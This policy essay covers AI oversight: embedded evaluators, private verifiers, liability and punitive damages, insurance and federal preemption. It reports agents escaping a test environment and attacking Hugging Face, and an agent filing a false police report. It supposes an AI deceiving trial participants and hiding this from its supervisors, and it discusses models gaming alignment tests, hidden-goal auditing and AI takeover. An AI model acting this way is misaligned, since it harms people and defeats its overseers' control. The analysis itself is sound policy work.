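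OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is normal when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use. A delay of several months would be more harmful, because the report might describe a model no longer in use. The rule against publishing Transluce's results on internal models is a bigger gap, since a company's most capable systems are often unreleased. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to that committee.

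Despite these limits, evaluators have already publicly contradicted the companies they evaluate. In August Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR found the private version of the report said it "seems plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public would have known only the more reassuring version if no outsider had read both.

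A METR review published on 20 October is similar. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models was low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it attributed little of this to the company's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR had begun the review under older terms that let Anthropic block or redact it, but Anthropic did neither. The company deserves credit for that, although a right to block makes criticism depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

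Apollo's pilot has gone less smoothly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work and might have left the team unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo could say so publicly because its agreement lets it explain the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

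### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank examiners, which Anthropic repeated in October, is accurate about where the evaluators work but misleading about their powers. Federal law lets bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. The examiners' agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives.

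METR's people work at Anthropic under a contract. If they conclude that a model is dangerous, they can publish that opinion but cannot stop the model's training or release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

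Around a hundred federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, compared with METR's six at Anthropic. Yet the bank examiners did not prevent a JPMorgan trading desk from losing about $6 billion that year. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them, which suggests that legal powers are useful only if officials are willing to use them.

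METR is free to publish its findings, and exists largely to do so, while bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential. A critic who thinks a company fears bad publicity more than a private warning could reasonably prefer METR's position, though publicity stops being a deterrent if the company decides to put up with it.

An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why the word "auditing" is still premature. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well is safe or has learned to pass the test. According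 to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face adds that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. They may also test a model alone and miss what it can do once a developer connects it to other software.

Voluntary evaluation raises few objections from people who favour limited government, because the state compels nobody. Compulsory evaluation, which Amodei wants, would raise a constitutional question. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries so closely regulated that officials could inspect a business without a warrant or a prior chance for the owner to object: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. AI is not among them, so Congress would probably have to let a company take its objection to a neutral judge before inspectors came in, which is a reasonable condition on the power to inspect.

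### How licensed private regulators would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more formal system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), under which AI companies would have to buy regulation from private firms licensed by the government. Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, with a legal benefit for companies that join, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The nonprofit Fathom promotes much the same idea under the name "independent verification organizations" and backed California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025.

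The plans differ in detail, but they follow roughly the same steps:

1. **The government sets the outcome.** It might specify an acceptable rate of serious accidents, or require a very low risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. It leaves the choice of tests to others.
2. **Private verifiers apply for a licence.** Each explains how its methods would achieve the outcome. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, California's attorney general would have chosen the verifiers for renewable terms of three years, after examining their plans for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own.
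3. **A developer chooses a verifier and pays it.** Hadfield and Clark would make this compulsory, while Ball and SB 813 would not.
4. **The verifier writes detailed standards and checks the developer against them.** Ball suggests an audit every year. A developer that falls short loses its certificate.
5. **A certified developer gets legal protection.** Ball would shield it from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing a model, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
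6. **The government checks the verifiers.** It can withdraw the licence of one that ignores violations.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Under Ball's plan, the developer would normally win without arguing over whether its safeguards were good enough. An early version of SB 813 offered certified developers a similar defence against claims for injury and property damage. Under a weaker protection, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the hospital could still win by proving otherwise, for example by showing that the developer had ignored its own engineers' warnings.

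SB 813 did not pass in 2025. Legislators' proposals in 2026 were more likely to include its verifiers than its legal protection. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, and the Great American AI Act includes audits, but neither bill has passed. The senator behind New York's amended law also proposed yearly outside checks. Compulsory audits without legal protection are simpler, but they lack the feature that made Ball's plan attractive to companies.

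### Why the idea appeals to people who distrust agencies

A single agency has to choose one way of testing AI, and everyone suffers if it chooses badly. Several verifiers could try different methods, hire specialists at salaries a government cannot pay, and change their tests as quickly as the models change. This answers much of Hayek's worry about what officials can know. Having a choice of verifiers also limits arbitrary power, because a developer whose verifier disliked its politics or its openly released models could go to another. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers helped to found in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its mark became a condition of doing business long before most governments took an interest.

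However, the government would still license the verifiers, so the risk of regulatory capture would remain. Clark and Ball also both have links to companies that verifiers would examine. These links don't make their arguments wrong, but legislators should be aware of them before offering those companies protection from lawsuits.

The first step is also harder for AI than for electrical equipment. Faulty toasters cause fires often enough that an insurer soon learns whether a testing laboratory is any good. The catastrophes that frontier AI might cause are rare or have never happened. If a careless verifier let companies run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The government could not tell that verifier from an excellent one by its record, so it would have to judge the verifier's methods. Judging them would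 require much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

The more familiar difficulty is that the verifier is paid by the companies it checks. Suppose its only clients are three AI companies, each paying $10 million a year. Refusing one of them a certificate would immediately put a third of its income at risk, while a danger it overlooked might not appear for years. Even an honest verifier could respond to this pressure by giving a good client the benefit of the doubt.

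### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when private judgements carry legal weight. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Government rules also made high grades valuable, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were selling these regulatory privileges, so an issuer would pay for a good grade even if investors learned nothing from it. A certificate that protected an AI company from lawsuits would be valuable for the same reason.

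The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Those numbers do not prove that the fees were to blame. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and many investors with their own money at stake made the same mistake. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 complex bundles of debt and found stronger signs of favouritism. A leading agency had often given triple-A grades to a larger share of a bundle than its own model supported, and the bundles with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

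The change in who paid for bond ratings provides a cleaner test. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, the change in who paid is the most plausible explanation.

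Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher grades and became worse at predicting defaults. Competition did not improve the ratings because the customers paying for them wanted higher grades, not more accurate ones.

The same thing can happen when the overseers are public. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge American mortgage lender, changed its type of banking charter to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. This is a problem for the libertarian case for private regulators, because a developer that is free to leave an unreasonable verifier is also free to leave a strict one.

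### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to repair an audit market comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

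The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system that lasted two years, leaving the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so an unhappy plant could not withhold it. Independent engineers revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

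Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the real figure at 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it did not. The plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop overall that came mainly from the dirtiest plants.

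Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Replacing bad auditors with good ones would therefore not have been enough, because the auditors already knew how to take an honest reading and did so when they had an incentive to. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

Because the researchers introduced the first three changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also had advantages that AI oversight lacks. Engineers can measure soot and check each other's measurements. Plant operators had reason to care about honest reports because the regulator could close their plants, whereas METR's reports go to the public, which has no such power.

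### Redesigning the system for AI

The first change is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. A public body could keep a list of qualified verifiers, assign one to each company at random and rotate them every few years. The list would be short at present, because few organisations understand frontier models and several have worked with the same two companies. The body would also have to exclude verifiers with a conflict of interest from each draw. But even a random choice among four verifiers would make it hard for a company to punish a strict one by taking its business elsewhere.

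Pooled fees would be easier to introduce. Each frontier developer would pay a levy into a pool, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computation, and the pool would pay the verifiers at a fixed rate. Anthropic already supports the principle. Whoever controls the pool would gain some power over the verifiers, so a legislature should fix the rates in advance and limit the reasons for stopping payments to a verifier.

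Repeat checks are harder for AI because there is no physical quantity like soot to measure, but researchers can create a known answer by planting a flaw in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data. A government could run such tests on its verifiers every year and pay more to those that found the flaws. The result also supports the critics of OpenAI's restrictions, because evaluators with too little access may miss what others find. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed by itself, so a good score would only show that a verifier can find planted flaws.

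Inspectors should be assigned at random but left free to decide where to look. In another experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the number of government inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random, but pollution hardly changed. They estimated that inspections that officials aimed at suspected polluters cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This result counts against binding overseers with fixed rules, and it is a good argument against an agreement that confines an evaluator to one training run or a list of approved employees.

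The legal reward for certification should also be modest. Full immunity would make a certificate so valuable that every company would look for the verifier most likely to grant one. A presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, would give developers a reason to take part and let courts correct a verifier's mistake. Verifiers should also have to wait before taking jobs with the companies they have examined.

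These changes would remove some of what made private regulation attractive. If a public body assigns and pays the verifiers, developers can no longer choose the one that offers the best value, and the system starts to resemble a small agency that uses contractors. Verifiers could still compete for places on the list by inventing better tests and finding more planted flaws, which is the kind of competition the public needs. Supporters of limited government could accept this because no official would decide which models may exist.

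Such a reform can be hard to get through a legislature. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to complex debt, so that issuers could not pick the most generous one. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and most issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their debt.

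## Liability and insurance: California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has already done, whereas evaluators and auditors look for dangers before anyone is hurt. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The case is an early test of how courts will treat AI that escapes its developer's control, a problem that many people who distrust regulators would prefer to leave to the courts.

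### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta makes two claims in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which means interfering with a right a whole community shares, such as the use of a road.

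He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", after deliberately leaving out protections built into its public products. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company broke its internal policies and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

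The deception claim is probably easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The public nuisance claim is less predictable. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right the public shares. Bonta answers that agents also broke into other organisations' systems, and that a future escape could threaten almost anything connected to the internet.

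The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any resulting profits and return money it obtained improperly. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They would be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting some 240,000 deceptive communications about its pelvic implants. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

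OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman as saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The claim about other laboratories seems to be true. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. But a common failing can still be unlawful. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although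 few tugs carried them at the time.

The case is at its earliest stage, and no judge has ruled on the claims. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he repeated that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The lawsuit may reveal a good deal even if the state loses, because a judge can now order OpenAI to hand over more material. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

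### Why many libertarians prefer courts

A plaintiff normally has to show a court that somebody was harmed, whereas a regulator can forbid a product because it expects harm. The injured person decides whether to sue, so no official chooses whom to pursue. A court that awards damages also lets the company decide how to prevent the next accident, which fits Hayek's view that the people closest to a problem know most about it. Thierer relies heavily on liability law in his case for permissionless innovation.

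Libertarians disagree about when a company should have to pay for harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended strict liability on broadly libertarian grounds in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), arguing that a person who injures someone should generally bear the loss. Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, also rejected the negligence standard in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), but he wanted victims to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt and opposed legal action over mere risk.

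California's suit has few of the features that libertarians like about courts. The plaintiff is the state, not Hugging Face, and much of the complaint concerns future danger. If Bonta wins, a judge may tell OpenAI how to contain and monitor its models. Critics called similar suits against tobacco and gun companies "regulation by litigation." The judge would have less technical expertise than an agency but also less power, because an order would bind only OpenAI, would have to be based on evidence the company could challenge, and could be appealed.

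The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for relying on liability, though he doesn't present it as a libertarian argument. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he starts from the fact that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. If they had to pay for the harm, they would look for the cheapest ways to prevent it. He thinks agencies are badly placed to write the rules because the laboratories understand the technology better.

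Weil prefers strict liability. A court that applies negligence has to decide what reasonable care means in a field with few settled practices, and a developer that follows those practices has no legal reason to invent better ones. Under strict liability, a developer gains from any research that prevents harm. Noema published an essay that makes the same case. It compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which courts already impose strict liability.

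The usual objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit from their models, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage useful work. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the useful work directly, and that this is better than letting developers injure people without paying for it.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a company runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year. If the company is worth $1.4 trillion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $1.4 billion a year. Liability therefore gives them a financial reason to care about only about a seventh of the risk.

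That gap can lead a company to reject a precaution that is clearly worthwhile. A safety measure that cost $3 billion a year and halved the risk would save society an expected $5 billion. A court might well find the company negligent for leaving it out. But the measure would save the owners only $0.7 billion, so on financial grounds they would reject it.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It is worse with smaller companies. A developer worth $20 billion running the same risk would expect to lose $20 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the expected harm. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but liability would add little to those reasons. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes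 too large for anyone to compensate.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge the company while it can still pay. He would add punitive damages when an AI system does limited damage in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish and deter.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

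Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm that the company's conduct could have been expected to cause. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure for all such injuries. E_P is 1 if precautions that halved the injuries would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10 percent. In the drug trial, each participant accounts for a hundredth of the compensable harm and the last fraction is 1, so S is a hundredth of $2 billion.

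The rarer near misses are, the larger the awards have to be. In the earlier example of a company worth $1.4 trillion, ordinary liability leaves out $8.6 billion of expected harm a year. The table shows how much the company would have to pay after each near miss to make up the difference.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $17 billion | 1% |
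| 10% | $86 billion | 6% |
| 1% | $860 billion | 61% |
| 0.5% | $1.7 trillion | 123% |

Near misses would have to be about six times as common as catastrophes for the method to cover the whole risk. Below that ratio, even an award of everything the company owned would be too small. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if warnings are unlikely. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI will produce some warnings, but a system capable of disempowering humanity might behave well until it was ready to act.

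The method also fails if extinction is at all likely. Weil applies the formula to a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $10 million, somewhat less than American regulators often assume, that risk has an expected cost of $82 billion. If the chance were higher than about 1 in 59,000, the expected cost would exceed the value of a $1.4 trillion company. Irving and Hubinger think the danger is thousands of times greater than that, and people who agree with them need some other way to prevent extinction.

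Weil also concedes that American law is an obstacle to his proposal. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, the drug-trial participants would receive $90 million in total, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would include nearly everyone a catastrophe might have killed. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change the rules on punitive damages, but they can't override the Constitution.

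Juries might also be poor judges of the risk. If the drug-trial jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the company would owe $20 billion instead of $2 billion, and AI experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that every AI policy depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. His own method limits that advantage, because he wants the jury to estimate what a reasonable developer would have believed before the failure. The jury can use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise its estimate of their probability.

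In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil grants that companies might respond to these incentives by eliminating the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe, so he wants the formula to give heavy weight to the link between the two. Companies might also hide near misses. American aviation discourages this by offering pilots protection from penalties when they promptly report an unintentional violation. An AI law could similarly reduce the award against companies that reported an incident quickly and increase it for those that concealed one.

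Someone who prefers courts because plaintiffs must show harm has reason to be uneasy about this idea, since most of the damages would compensate for a catastrophe that never happened. But the participants in the drug trial were hurt, so the company would not be sued over risk alone, as it might be under a licensing law.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy its system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital. The developer would pay for the risk through its premiums before anyone was hurt, and the insurer would have its own money at stake when it judged the developer's safety.

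Insurance would help most with small companies. If the $20 billion developer had to buy $100 billion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $100 million a year. Added to the $20 million it already expected to lose, this would make its cost six times as high. An insurer could also lower the premium in return for better containment, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

However, insurers can't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe either. Aon, an insurance broker, estimated that the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. If they committed all of it to covering the $1.4 trillion company, which they would never do because they also have to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, the company and its insurers together could pay about a fifth of the damage. Insurers also have little experience on which to base prices for AI risks,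 and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies.

Weil admits that compulsory insurance is partly a form of advance regulation. It replaces an official's judgement with the judgement of competing insurers, which many libertarians would consider an improvement. But a legislature would still set the amount of cover, and if it required more than any insurer would sell, the requirement would become a ban for all but the companies rich enough to insure themselves. Stigler would expect those companies to ask for a high amount.

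### Causation, scattered victims and misuse

Even when a company can pay, a victim has to prove that the company's model caused the harm. California made this easier with a law that took effect in January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law helps someone in Hugging Face's position, but not much when the model was only one of several causes.

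Suppose a model's advice raises a terrorist group's chance of carrying out an attack from 20 to 30 percent. If the attack succeeds, there is a one-in-three chance that the advice made the difference. Civil courts usually require a probability above one-half, so the victims would get nothing, even though the advice would have caused a third of such attacks. Courts could instead make the developer pay a third of the damage each time. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to recover from each major maker in proportion to its market share. Many libertarians would object to making a company pay without proof that it injured the person suing.

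Harm spread across many people creates a different problem. If an AI agent costs 20 million people $10 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody has a reason to hire a lawyer over $10. A class action, in which one case covers everyone affected, can solve this, and so can a lawsuit by the state. The state's ability to sue in such cases is the best defence of Bonta's role. But people who lose only money often have no negligence claim. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they had lost when residents moved away. Thousands of shops might be in the same position if an AI agent disabled a payment network.

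Some harms have no practical remedy in court. One of Weil's examples is election interference. In another, Meta publishes a powerful model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that hurts someone, but nobody could plausibly hold Meta responsible for the injury. American courts would also struggle to collect from a developer in a country that ignored their judgments, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce such judgments is feasible.

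Liability for misuse is the most actively contested question. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* quotes the state's allegation that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters. Florida's claims include negligence and product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a stalking victim separately sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knew her stalker was dangerous.

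The law usually blames the criminal rather than the maker of the tool, but a company may share responsibility if it could have foreseen the crime. Knowing that a particular user is dangerous is much stronger evidence of foreseeability than knowing that some users will be criminals. A broader rule would also have effects that limited-government writers should care about. If developers had to pay for any harm their customers caused, they would have good reason to monitor everyone's conversations and would probably refuse to publish model weights.

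### Proposals to shield AI companies from lawsuits

Some legislators want to restrict these lawsuits. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. Developers would have to publish certain information about their models and would lose the protection if they were reckless. Dean Ball's plan would go further in protecting certified companies, while Amodei thinks complying with federal rules should not give companies immunity. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley instead proposed a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court.

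The liability shield for childhood vaccines worked well. Lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of business in the early 1980s, which threatened the supply of vaccines that saved many more people than they injured. In 1986 Congress limited the suits and created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to compensate injured people. AI companies have a weaker case for a shield, because they are investing enormous sums despite the threat of litigation. Vaccine makers also had to get government approval for every product, the kind of control that AI companies' libertarian defenders want to avoid.

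A liability shield is especially awkward for people who oppose regulation because they think courts can deal with the harm. If Congress blocks lawsuits too, victims have no remedy, and the developer receives a subsidy equal to the damages it avoids. A narrower shield is easier to defend. A hospital that ignores clear instructions may deserve more of the blame than the developer whose model it misused, and small developers cannot afford to fight weak claims in fifty states.

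Congress used another kind of liability shield in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits what they owe after an accident, currently to roughly $16 billion. Weil rejects this model for AI because regulators have proven safety rules that can take the place of liability for reactors, but not for AI. With a $16 billion limit, the $1.4 trillion company would expect to pay $16 million a year for a risk that costs everyone else nearly $10 billion.

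## Federal override of state AI laws and the White House accord

Congress could shield AI companies from state legislatures as well as from lawsuits. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The Trump administration wants Congress to use it against state AI laws. In September 2026 the White House also got six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. The accord would matter more if preemption succeeded. If Congress cancelled the state rules and passed none of its own, frontier developers would be constrained only by their own promises and by general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence.

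### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced laws that treat AI like any other technology, laws that make it easier to deploy, and laws with criminal penalties. The clause would not have replaced the blocked laws with federal rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill and could have defeated it by voting no, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and opposed it as a violation of states' rights.

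Senate rules largely confine budget bills to fiscal matters, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States could still have regulated AI, but they might have lost funds. The Texas Tribune (2025) found opposition among Cruz's fellow Republicans in Texas, where state senator Angela Paxton called the provision "federal overreach". Texas had its own AI law due to take effect in 2026. Democrats in other states also objected. Hester and Marcus (2025) adapted *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* from an open letter signed by state legislators from Virginia to Colorado.

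Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists, then withdrew her support because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Alvarez, 2025). House Republican leaders tried again in November through the annual defence bill but had given up by early December. Other Republicans had opposed including it in that bill, Belanger (2025) reports in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

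### The order of December 2025

Trump had written in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". On 11 December he signed an executive order to pursue one. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on pressure. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband grants, a penalty Cruz had tried to write into law.

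The order also asked two agencies to examine whether they already had the power to preempt state AI laws. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* describes an earlier draft, which directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The order also called for draft legislation that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI.

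The lawsuits were bound to be difficult to win. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Courts would probably treat a California rule about AI models similarly.

The order did little to deter state legislators. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed. In March 2026 the White House (2026) sent Congress its legislative recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the recommendations, but that they caused conflict with Republican and Democratic states that had passed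 AI laws. By June, Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) had concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Jung works for TechFreedom, a think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, offered such a deal on 4 June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override fewer state laws than the moratorium and replace those laws with federal duties.

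| Measure | What it overrides | What it spares | What replaces state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House moratorium (May 2025)** | Nearly all state laws specific to AI, for ten years | General laws, laws that ease deployment, criminal laws | Nothing |
| **Executive order (December 2025)** | Nothing directly; it threatens lawsuits and lost grants | Its proposed legislation would spare child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI | Nothing yet |
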